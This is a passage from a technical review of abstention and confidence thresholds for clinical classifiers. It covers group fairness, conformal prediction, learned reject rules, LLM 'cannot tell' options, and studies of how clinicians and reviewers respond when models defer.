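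Some researchers are trying to find misleading features automatically, so far in images. The method in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) searches for groups of X-rays on which a classifier behaves differently. It rediscovered the chest-drain shortcut in a model for collapsed lungs and suggested a new one, in which heart-monitor cables affected the diagnosis of another lung condition. The study also suggests that the drain shortcut caused an unexplained accuracy gap between men and women, because the two sexes had drains at different rates. If so, an audit by sex could detect a gap whose real cause is the drain. In a related method from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model rates how likely each of 120 internal features of an image model is to be misleading, without seeing any drain labels.

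Another possible target, besides equal accuracy, is scores that mean the same thing in every group, which Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) aimed for in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*. They prove that if scores are calibrated within each group on a yes-or-no task, raising the threshold never lowers any group's accuracy or precision, because each step removes the answers least likely to be right. Calibration also implies an accuracy of at least 50%, because the chosen answer always has a probability of at least one half. Group B's 40% accuracy therefore shows that its scores are too high.

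To bring scores closer to this ideal, they train a separate classifier for each group on shared features, then penalize features for which a group's own classifier predicts better than that of a randomly chosen group. They compare this method with group DRO on three of the datasets above, measuring the gap in precision between the two groups that each misleading feature defines, such as X-rays with and without a device. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over all levels of coverage.

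| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Method of Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| CivilComments | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CheXpert-device | 6.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

Group DRO greatly narrowed the gap for photographs and halved it for online comments, but widened it for X-rays. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two studies counted different mistakes, and a fix can help with one type and not the other. Low precision on the X-rays came from patients who had a device but no fluid, whereas the earlier study also counted untreated patients whom the model missed.

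Calibration within groups is also limited, because it works for groups such as "patients without a drain" but not for "patients with fluid and no drain", where the correct answer is always "yes" and only a score of 1 would be calibrated. In a group where few people are sick, a perfectly calibrated model can be confidently wrong about most of the sick patients, as with the rare conditions in intensive care.

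The new method can also reduce accuracy. On census data from which the team had removed nearly all the high earners of one sex, it cut the average precision gap from 22.0 points to 2.1, but accuracy averaged over coverage fell from 93.1% to 88.7%.

### Later studies and a disagreement

Later work found similar problems in other kinds of data. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the finding to models that predict a number, where abstention can increase the error for a minority group while reducing it for the majority. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining on up to a quarter of cases lowered the error rate, but the methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), which used tables of personal data, abstaining on uncertain cases left miss rates up to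 40 points apart between demographic groups. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the gap to 20 points.

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, found instead that abstention narrowed the accuracy gap between patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over. They tested a standard model that sorted photographs of skin lesions into eight classes. As they withheld its most uncertain answers, accuracy improved in both groups. The model made more mistakes in one age group, but its uncertainty was also higher for those mistakes.

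The results probably differ because the studies chose their groups differently. Mehta and colleagues split patients by age, while Jones and colleagues built their groups around a feature that misled the model. Lesions in older patients may be harder to classify without the model giving wrong answers high confidence scores. So abstention seems to widen the gap when the weaker group's errors come from a shortcut, which doesn't lower scores, but not when they come from difficult cases, which tend to lower them.

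A model trained on equal numbers of images from each age group started with a smaller accuracy gap, but the gap grew as the model withheld more answers. Balancing the data required discarding thousands of training images, and overall accuracy was lower, so the poor results may reflect a weaker model. Group DRO gave mixed results on skin lesions but did better at predicting Alzheimer's test scores from brain scans, where the gap shrank with abstention. Some of the skin results are also noisy. The rarest class had only 24 test images per age group, so a single image could change that class's accuracy by about four percentage points.

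For clinical text, the evidence mostly consists of accuracy gaps measured without abstention:

- *Toward structuring real-world data* reports on a model that extracts tumour sites from cancer patients' notes. It was right for 69.6% of White patients but only 48.3% of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. Fewer than 2% of the words it relied on most pointed to ethnicity, so the researchers thought it unlikely that such words had caused the gap.
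- *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tested several models, including a small fine-tuned Llama, on two sets of patient records. In the MIMIC-IV data, Asian patients fared worst among racial groups on both fairness measures with most models.
- In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters did not differ significantly by age, sex or race. It did differ by length. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.92 for notes of at least 1,007 words and 0.72 for shorter ones.

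These figures don't show what a threshold would do. If GPT-4o were also less confident about short notes, abstention would probably narrow the accuracy gap between short and long notes. If it were equally confident about both, a threshold would leave most of the extra errors on short notes in place. A hospital can find out only by measuring accuracy again with the threshold applied.

### Auditing a threshold by group

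A classifier can meet an overall accuracy target while performing poorly on a small group. If 2% of the labels accepted under the cancer registries' 97% target came from a group where only 80% were right, the classifier would still meet the target with 97.4% accuracy for everyone else.

To check a threshold, developers need test documents with known labels and group membership. For each group, they should record:

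1. accuracy with no threshold,
2. accuracy among the documents labelled at the chosen threshold,
3. coverage at that threshold,
4. how many true cases the system labelled, withheld and rejected,
5. the accuracy that the group-agnostic formula gives.

If accuracy falls from the first figure to the second, the threshold is making the group's remaining labels less reliable. If accuracy rises but stays well below the fifth figure, the group's errors have unusually high confidence scores, and someone should read them to check whether the classifier is relying on a shortcut. The fourth item identifies sick patients whom the system confidently labels healthy, since overall accuracy can hide these errors when most of the group is healthy.

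The groups should be defined by more than age, sex and race. For notes, it makes sense to also group by hospital, document type, length, and whether the note mentions treatment for the disease. Combinations of these characteristics matter as well. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing work on abstention for usually checking fairness only in broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

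Coverage should be checked separately from accuracy because two groups can get equally accurate labels while one gets far fewer of them. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict pupils' answers and abstain on 20% of cases overall. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. This was not unfair by the study's criterion, since no group had more predictions withheld than the difficulty of predicting its answers would explain. In a hospital, the same difference would still mean that one group waits for a reviewer more often. *Generalization*, an article on AI for patients, warns that deferral could add to existing injustice if it consistently excludes marginalized groups.

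As with rare classes, a random sample contains few documents from a small group, so sampling the group directly takes less labeling. Even then, a measured accuracy of 90% on 100 labeled documents has a margin of error of about six points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a group with 70% accuracy from one with 90%, but not 87% from 90%.

Setting a higher threshold for the weaker group can work if the group's accuracy rises quickly enough, but it wouldn't in the example with bell-shaped margins. If group B starts at 40% accuracy, every increase in the threshold lowers its accuracy. If it starts at 60%, it would reach 90% only at a threshold where the classifier answers fewer than one document in 10,000. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) offers a way to set the share of answers each group receives, but the method assumes that people can handle the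 withheld cases accurately and fairly.

If the audit finds a group like B, and staff can recognize its documents without knowing the diagnosis, the safest temporary measure is to have a person review all of those documents. For the X-ray model, a person would review every "no" for a patient without a drain, including those with a score of 0.99. The reviewers' decisions could then provide the labelled examples that group DRO needs.

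## Alternatives to a threshold on the top score

A threshold uses only one number per document, the top score, so it can't separate wrong labels from right ones that score just as high. Developers have tried to do better by training a separate rule for abstaining, outputting sets of possible labels, checking whether a note resembles earlier ones, and giving language models the option not to answer. Some of these methods are thresholds chosen in a different way, and some of the reported gains come from comparisons with a poorly chosen threshold.

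### Training a rule for when to abstain

Chow's reject rule, which withholds a label whose probability is too low, is the best possible policy for a classifier that uses the true probabilities (the Bayes classifier). Real classifiers only approximate those probabilities. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue that a threshold is generally not the best rule for such classifiers, and they give a simple case in which no threshold works.

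Suppose a classifier assigns a number $x$ to each of 1,000 notes. It labels a note "yes" if $x$ is above 0 and "no" otherwise, and its confidence is the distance of $x$ from 0.

| Value of $x$ | Notes | With the disease | Answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 200 | 100 | No | 100 |
| −2 to 0 | 400 | 0 | No | 400 |
| Above 0 | 400 | 400 | Yes | 400 |

Without abstention, 90% of answers are right. A threshold that withholds the 200 notes with scores closest to 0 removes only right answers, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. A rule that withholds every note scoring below −2 also withholds 200 notes, but it leaves no errors. The notes below −2 might be very short ones that mention no symptoms because the doctor wrote almost nothing.

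Cortes and colleagues trained two functions together, one that picks the label and one that decides whether to answer. They tested this on seven small datasets, none of them text, with a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.25 for each abstention. Their method had a lower average penalty per example than a confidence threshold on six of the seven datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. In the best case, the average fell from 0.158 to 0.043.

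They also compared error rates after adjusting the threshold to withhold the same share of examples as their method, but at least one of those results looks wrong. On one dataset, the threshold method's error rate reportedly rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when it withheld 17.2% of examples instead of 13.6%. Withholding another 3.6% of the examples can't raise the error rate that much if the classifier stays the same.

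With many labels, a common design adds "abstain" to the list as one more label. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derive a training loss for it. If $y$ is the correct label, $c$ the cost of abstaining and $\ell$ an ordinary training loss, the classifier minimizes

$$\ell(y) + (1-c)\,\ell(\text{abstain})$$

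Each training document therefore counts once as an example of its correct label and $1-c$ times as an example of "abstain". With the usual logarithmic loss, an ideal learner would give each label a score proportional to its true probability, and "abstain" a score proportional to $1-c$. It would then abstain whenever no label's probability exceeds $1-c$, which is Chow's rule. The extra label can beat a threshold only if the learner falls short of this ideal.

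Real classifiers always fall short of the ideal, but training them to abstain doesn't guarantee a gain. The cancer registries' abstaining network did slightly worse than the best threshold. Mao and colleagues got better results on three sets of photographs by training the classifier first and the abstention score afterwards, which also makes it easier to add abstention to an existing system.

### Predicting which notes the classifier gets wrong

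*DeepTag*, the 2018 program for veterinary notes, is an early example of this two-step approach in clinical text. It scores each note on 42 disease codes, and a note has eight codes on average, so it has no single top score to compare with a threshold. To withhold whole notes, the developers had to combine the 42 scores into one.

Their baseline used a formula for this. It takes the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ as the confidence for each code, where $p$ is the code's probability, and calculates the chance of getting a given number of codes right, assuming errors are independent. If the confidence is 0.98 for every code, the chance that all 42 are right is $0.98^{42}$, or 43%. A note can therefore need review even when confidence is high for every code.

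The alternative was a small neural network that learned to predict how well DeepTag would do on a note. According to the *DeepTag* supplement, the developers tried four inputs (the confidences, the probabilities, the raw numbers behind the probabilities, and the vector that represents the note) and two targets (the share of codes that were right, and the training loss). The version they chose predicts the share of right codes from the 42 confidences. As they withheld more notes, up to 90%, the quality of the remaining labels rose faster than with the formula. They published this result as curves, without numerical values. Some of the other versions did no better than the formula.

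The network was trained on the same notes as DeepTag. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on the notes it was trained on, so the network had fewer errors to learn from than it would encounter in use. A separate set of labelled notes would have been a better choice. The method also relies on new notes resembling the old ones. DeepTag got every code right on 48.4% of test notes from the university hospital that supplied its training data, but on only 17.4% of notes from a private practice. A network trained to detect DeepTag's errors at the hospital may therefore miss its errors at the practice.

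### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The system can output a label if it is the only one in the set, and abstains if the set contains several labels or none. The chosen rate holds even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a separate set of labelled documents, called the calibration set. With 99 calibration notes and a tolerance of 10%, it works like this:

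1. For each calibration note, take the probability the classifier gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high result means the correct label looked unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new note, include every label whose result is at most 0.70, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

A note with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.35 for bronchitis and 0.10 for asthma gets the set "pneumonia or bronchitis", so the system abstains. A note with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the same diagnoses gets only "pneumonia".

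The guarantee requires the new note to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration notes, meaning that the joint probability of all 100 notes is the same in any order. The new note's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. A new hospital, a new note template or a change in coding rules can break exchangeability.

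With two labels, this procedure is a threshold on the top probability. In the example, the set contains one label exactly when that probability is above 0.70. Conformal prediction then changes only how someone picks the threshold, and it can't fix a poor ranking.

The guarantee also applies across all the sets, so accuracy can be lower among the labels the system outputs. Suppose a two-label system processes 1,000 notes and 900 of its sets contain the correct label. If 500 sets contain both labels, they must include the correct one, so all 100 errors are among the 500 single-label sets. The system's selective accuracy, measured on those 500, is then 80%, although the 90% guarantee holds.

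Prediction sets can also fall short of the 90% target when the calibration set is small. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, while a hospital usually calibrates once. They repeatedly calibrated a classifier of tissue images with a 90% target. With 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the attempts gave prediction sets that contained the correct label less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this no longer happened.

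The 19% is about what theory predicts. With 10 images, the cut-off is the largest of the 10 results, and it is too low if all 10 come from the easiest 85% of images. The chance of that is $0.85^{10}$, or 20%.

### A guarantee for each class

A guarantee that limits the average error rate across all documents can still allow a much higher error rate for a rare disease. If 100 of 1,000 notes describe true cases and the tolerance is 5%, 50 prediction sets may miss the correct label, and all 50 could belong to true cases. Mondrian conformal prediction avoids this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class from that class's calibration documents. The 5% tolerance then applies separately to true cases and non-cases, so about 5 of the 100 true cases would get a set without the disease. This guarantee still holds if prevalence changes, as long as the documents within each class stay similar.

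This approach requires more labelled documents. At a 1% tolerance, each class needs at least 99 calibration cases. If a class has fewer, the method has to include its label in every set.

With two classes and the usual score, the Mondrian method gives two limits. The system answers "yes" above one and "no" below the other, as in the cost rules from the second section, but the limits come from a permitted error rate for each class instead of the costs of errors and reviews.

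### HIV suspicion in Spanish notes

Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, combined Mondrian prediction with a check for unusual records. Using 63,802 notes on 13,642 patients at a hospital near Madrid, they tried to identify patients whom a doctor would suspect of having HIV. A patient counted as suspected if a doctor had ordered an HIV test and the record showed a condition that can indicate HIV. The team removed HIV acronyms and testing recommendations from the notes so that the model couldn't rely on them.

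The model splits each patient's notes into as many as 64 overlapping pieces, turns each piece into a vector, and learns how much weight to give each one in a combined vector for the patient. It gives an automatic answer only if the record passes two checks:

- The conformal set contains exactly one label.
- The patient's vector is close enough to those of earlier patients with the same predicted label.

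The second check addresses confident errors on records unlike anything in the training data. The team groups the training patients within each class, because suspects can have very different histories. It then measures the distance from the new patient to the centre of the nearest group, adjusting for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The team sets the limit so that 99% of correctly classified validation patients fall within it.

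At a 1% tolerance, the team compared several models on 1,373 test patients, 218 of them suspects. The language model without the learned weighting answered for 47.8% of patients and deferred 50.5% of the suspects (about 110 people). The ensemble with the best ranking, which averages ten models, answered for 67.7% of patients and deferred 33.2% of the suspects (about 72). Both used the same two checks, so the improvement came from a better classifier, not from replacing a threshold.

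Loosening the tolerance had a large effect on the ensemble. The F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision, is calculated here only for the patients who got an automatic answer.

| Tolerance | Patients answered automatically | Suspects deferred | F2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.7% | 33.2% | 0.982 |
| 2% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 0.969 |
| 5% | 91.3% | 10.2% | 0.913 |

The comparison with a plain threshold was at a 5% tolerance:

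| Rule for deferring | Patients answered automatically | F2 score | Cost-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on uncertainty | 99.3% | 0.824 | 0.788 |
| Distance check only | 98.8% | 0.831 | 0.788 |
| Conformal check only | 92.6% | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| Both checks | 91.3% | 0.913 | 0.755 |

The table only partly supports Morales-Sánchez and colleagues' conclusion that both checks are necessary. Almost all of the rise in F2 comes from the conformal check, and the distance check adds 0.011, well within the margin of error. The threshold withheld predictions for only 0.7% of patients, against 8.7% for the two checks together. A stricter threshold that withheld 8.7% might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

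The distance check may still be useful for the few records it catches. In some of them, the model had based its prediction on terms such as "schizoaffective" or "vulvovaginitis", which had hardly influenced its predictions on the validation patients. A threshold would accept such records if their scores were high.

The model may also have been right to flag some of its false positives. Many of them mentioned hepatitis C or tuberculosis, for which guidelines recommend an HIV test, but the reference data counted these patients as non-suspects because their doctors had not ordered one.

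### What the HIV study's costs imply

The cost-weighted score in the table compares the total penalty for a system's decisions with the penalty expected by chance. The penalties are uneven because a missed HIV diagnosis delays treatment and risks further infections:

| Decision | Patient is a suspect | Patient is not a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer "no" | 1 | 0 |
| Defer to a doctor | 0.5 | 0.25 |

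Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is a suspect. The expected penalty is $0.5(1-p)$ for "yes", $p$ for "no" and $0.25 + 0.25p$ for deferral. All three are equal at $p = 1/3$. The lowest expected penalty comes from "no" when $p$ is below $1/3$ and from "yes" when it is above. With these penalties and calibrated probabilities, deferring is therefore never better than the best automatic answer.

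This helps explain why the two rules that deferred almost no patients got the highest cost-weighted scores, although their lead is within the margin of error. It also explains why the ensemble's score rose from 0.576 at a 1% tolerance to 0.755 at 5%. The F2 score excludes deferred patients, so it rewards deferral, while these penalties discourage it.

The team also tried other penalties. In one scenario, for a health system with plenty of staff, the penalty is 0.25 for a false positive, 0.25 for deferring a suspect and 0.1 for deferring a non-suspect. Deferral then has the lowest expected penalty when $p$ is between about 0.12 and 0.38. A hospital should do this calculation with its own penalties before choosing a tolerance, because a 1% tolerance can sound safe but defer many patients for whom an automatic answer would be better.

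### Limiting the share of wrong labels

The most relevant guarantee for someone using the output is about the labels the system gives. The false discovery rate is the expected share of those labels that are wrong, so a limit of 5% corresponds to a precision of 95%. StratCP, a method from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), limits this rate for the patients on whom doctors act and gives a separate guarantee for the rest.

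To illustrate the first step, suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration patients had a wrong label scoring above 0.9. Among 1,000 new patients of the same kind, about 10 wrong labels should score that high. If 200 new patients score above 0.9, about 5% of their labels should be wrong, which just meets the limit. If only 100 do, the expected share is 10%, so the method must be stricter. StratCP does this calculation more formally with p-values, which measure how unusual such a high score would be for a wrong label.

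The remaining patients get sets of possible labels. These patients are harder to classify than average, so a cut-off calibrated on all patients would give them sets that too often miss the correct label. StratCP recalibrates using only calibration patients whom it would also have deferred. It can favour sets of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of a disease, so that the doctor gets a more useful list.

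The lab tested StratCP on medical images with a 5% error limit. In a task with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients and standard conformal prediction selected 97.5, both within the limit. When predicting a gene mutation in brain tumours, 4.6% of StratCP's selected labels were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method.

StratCP was compared with a top-score threshold for predicting which brain tumour patients would live at least 18 months. StratCP was right for 95.4% of the patients it selected, and the threshold was right for 77.7% of those it selected. This shows only that the threshold used was too low. A fairer comparison would use a threshold chosen on labelled patients to reach 95% precision.

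A companion paper with the same title, *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to models of electronic health records, for tasks such as predicting length of stay and pancreatic cancer. It reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious classes. Neither paper classifies free-text notes, and both methods need labelled data from patients where the hospital will use the system.

### Phrases from drug labels and radiology reports

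Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, set the same kind of limit for language models that extract phrases from medical text. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports. Each phrase's confidence score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

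On the X-ray reports, both Llama and GPT-4.1 were overconfident. No threshold kept either model's errors within a 5% limit, so the system withheld everything. With a 10% limit, it withheld 19.6% of Llama's phrases and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Llama's scores separated right phrases from wrong ones better.

A limit on the average error rate can miss a section with many errors, as happened with the drug labels. Across all sections, 2.3% of phrases were wrong, so a single 5% limit accepted every phrase. But in the section on use in children, about 26% of the 1,954 phrases were wrong. That section contained under 2% of all phrases and about a fifth of the errors. When each section had its own limit, the system withheld every phrase in the section on children. Another language model judged which phrases were right, so these figures depend partly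 on its accuracy.

Shrestha and Kim's results don't support their claim that the method guarantees the error limit. At the 10% limit for X-ray reports, precision on the test data was 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama, below the promised 90%. The method is an ordinary threshold sweep with no allowance for chance. They also split the data by phrase instead of by report, so phrases from one report could be in both halves, and new reports could be harder than the test data.

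A method that allows for chance may not be able to support a useful guarantee. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests whether there is enough evidence to support a limit on severe errors in three medical imaging settings. The evidence was enough to certify a 5% limit for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but not enough to certify a 1% limit in any of the three settings. Refusing to certify a limit is more useful to a hospital than giving an unsupported guarantee, because it shows that the hospital needs more labelled cases or a looser limit.

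### Asking a language model to abstain

Some language models give no usable confidence score, so developers may add an answer option such as "cannot tell from this note" to the prompt. This takes almost no effort and requires labelled documents only to check whether it works.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested abstention on multiple-choice medical exam questions. They used each question in four forms: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key information removed, and one with both changes. For each form, they recorded how often the models abstained and used conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers, with a larger set meaning more uncertainty.

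Adding the option usually made the sets larger, and it had a much larger effect than removing key information. This suggests that models need an explicit way to decline, because missing information alone doesn't raise their uncertainty enough. Part of the increase may be automatic, though, since an extra option gives each set one more possible member. There were exceptions, including GPT-4.1 in some settings.

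Even when given the option, the models seldom abstained when they should have. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of a sample of questions with information removed, but the models abstained on only 13.16% of the questions in that group. When the models did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention and the models abstained on 5 of the 38. If the sample was that small, the true rate of abstaining when it was right could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, which is still low.

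Other changes to the prompt, such as adding worked examples or telling the models to reason step by step, hardly changed how often they abstained. Turning on the "thinking" mode in Qwen models made them abstain slightly less. Larger models weren't consistently better at abstaining, so a newer model needs its own test before anyone relies on it to abstain.

An exam question with a fact removed is also simpler than a long clinical note, where the missing fact may be on another page or in another document. A developer could test the "cannot tell" option on real notes by deleting the sentences that support a diagnosis and counting how often the model still assigns it. If the model reports token probabilities, the developer can also use labelled notes to set a threshold on the probability of the "cannot tell" answer. Otherwise, the only way to make the model more cautious is to reword the prompt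 and test it again.

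## What happens to the withheld documents

Withheld documents still need a decision, so the accuracy of the whole system depends partly on the people who review them. Let $c$ be the coverage, $e$ the classifier's error rate on the documents it labels, and $r$ the reviewers' error rate on the documents it withholds. Then

$$\text{total error} = c\,e + (1-c)\,r$$

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 notes and gets 5% of those wrong, which makes 40 errors. Reviewers read the other 200 notes and get 20% of them wrong, which makes another 40 errors, so the overall error rate is 8%.

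If the classifier had labelled all 1,000 notes, it would have made 120 errors (12%), 80 of them on the 200 notes it now withholds. The reviewers make only 40 errors on those 200 notes, so sending them for review removes a third of the errors and lowers the overall error rate to 8%. If the same reviewers would also get 8% wrong when reading all 1,000 notes, the system is no more accurate than they are, but it saves labour because they read only 200. To be more accurate than the reviewers, the system would need a classifier that makes fewer errors than they do on the 800 notes it keeps, whereas in this example both make 40.

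The reviewers' error rate $r$ has to be measured on the withheld notes, because notes that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. Using the reviewers' average error rate of 8% instead of 20% gives a total of 5.6%, which makes the system seem more accurate than both the classifier and the reviewers.

### Clinicians who know that the model abstained

An error rate measured on the right documents can still mislead if the reviewers were working without AI. Many evaluations of abstention combine a model's answers with decisions that people made separately, and assume people would decide the same way after a model abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

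The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own treatment. A patient may have more than one of these conditions or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100, based on the chest X-ray and other data from the patient's record. The clinicians were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 125 saw all the model's predictions. The other 134 clinicians saw most of them, but for some causes saw only a message that the model "defers to you".

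The researchers built the abstention mechanism by hand, using the correct diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions. About 10% of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 91% of the 107 it showed. The table covers only decisions about the 28 withheld predictions.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
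| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(These estimates come from a revised version of the paper. The first version put diagnostic accuracy at 66% without AI, 56% with the wrong predictions shown and 64% with them withheld.)

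Withholding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the clinicians made different errors. They missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical image models, cites the study as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments, which overstates the result for diagnoses.

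Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, too little treatment may do more harm than too much. A hospital that looked only at diagnostic accuracy would miss this harm.

### Why abstention might lead to missed treatments

Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, before showing any abstentions, the researchers had clinicians tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves. Clinicians may still have forgotten this while reading a case.

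Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things that come to mind easily as more likely. If the model shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, a clinician may settle on pneumonia and stop looking. This would be a particular risk in diagnosis coding, where a system often outputs some codes for a note and withholds others.

The first version of the paper also suggested that abstention might trigger slower, more deliberate thinking. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). It isn't obvious why more careful thought would lead to less treatment.

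Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the harm from abstention. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with abstention than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The team didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference is weak evidence that training would solve the problem.

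The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison because clinicians might have treated less as the survey went on. However, for the causes where the model's predictions were mostly right, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases, from 15% to 11% in the abstention group. General fatigue therefore seems unlikely, although the helpful predictions could have hidden some of it.

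### What a real threshold would change

A real threshold filters predictions by confidence rather than by whether they are correct, so clinicians would still see some confident errors. In this study, seeing wrong predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by 10 points. A real threshold would also withhold many correct predictions. At the cancer registries, for example, about 73% of the withheld histology labels would have been right. Seeing correct predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to about 86% in this study, and clinicians would lose that benefit when correct predictions were withheld. The recovery in accuracy is therefore probably close to the best that abstention could achieve with this model.

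The increase in missed treatments is harder to generalize. If it comes from how people interpret the message, it could happen whenever a system abstains, including on easy cases. The study also had no group that saw a blank field instead of a message, so it can't show whether the message helped.

The withheld cases were harder for people too. Without AI, clinicians got 80% of diagnoses right where the model was mostly right, but only 63% where it was mostly wrong. If a hospital had automatically accepted the 107 displayed predictions and left the other 28 cases to clinicians, the total error by the formula would have been about 15%, compared with 24% for clinicians alone and 26% for the model alone. With an ordinary threshold, the total would probably be higher.

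Abstention can also affect how people use the labels they do see. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal-finance decisions, either every time or only some of the time. People who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept the advice when they received it only some of the time, apparently because judging it every time was tiring, while non-experts tended to be less likely to accept it.

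Doctors and professional coders would presumably resemble the experts. That would be useful if nearly all the displayed labels were right, but it would make confident errors more dangerous. The experiment can't measure that risk, because all its advice was sound and the system abstained at random. Among the clinicians with respiratory patients, abstention made little difference to accuracy on the predictions they saw.

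### The mix of cases in the queue

The reviewers' error rate can also depend on which other documents are in the queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three ways of choosing cases for deferral, including an ordinary threshold on the top probability, all disproportionately selected the rarer class. On chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, a threshold that withheld 10% of all images withheld 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

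If the test images had the same prevalence, about 32 in 1,000 would show a collapsed lung, and about 15 of those would be among the 100 withheld images. Reviewers would see the condition in about 15% of the images they checked, almost five times its overall rate. The effect was stronger in a set of tweets sorted by offensiveness. When the researchers removed most of the training examples of one class, its share of the withheld tweets rose from 47% to 92%.

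They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People correctly identified 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were. All three groups saw images from the same collection, so the difference came from the proportion of smooth galaxies.

Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided queues, the longer the run, the more often people were wrong when they switched. Earlier research on baggage checks and mammograms found a different error, in which people overlook targets because they are rare.

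It isn't clear which error would be more common in clinical notes. If coders behaved like the galaxy sorters, they would add the label too often when 85% of the notes in their queue lacked the disease. Telling them the expected mix might help, though the study didn't test this. Changing the threshold changes which notes enter the queue, so the reviewers' error rate needs to be measured again afterwards.

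### Sending withheld texts to a second model

A hospital can also send withheld documents to another model, which is faster and cheaper than a person. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) tried this in *L2D-Clinical* on sentences from medical case reports, some of which described a harmful drug effect. The first model was BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. The second was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model given five examples in its prompt.

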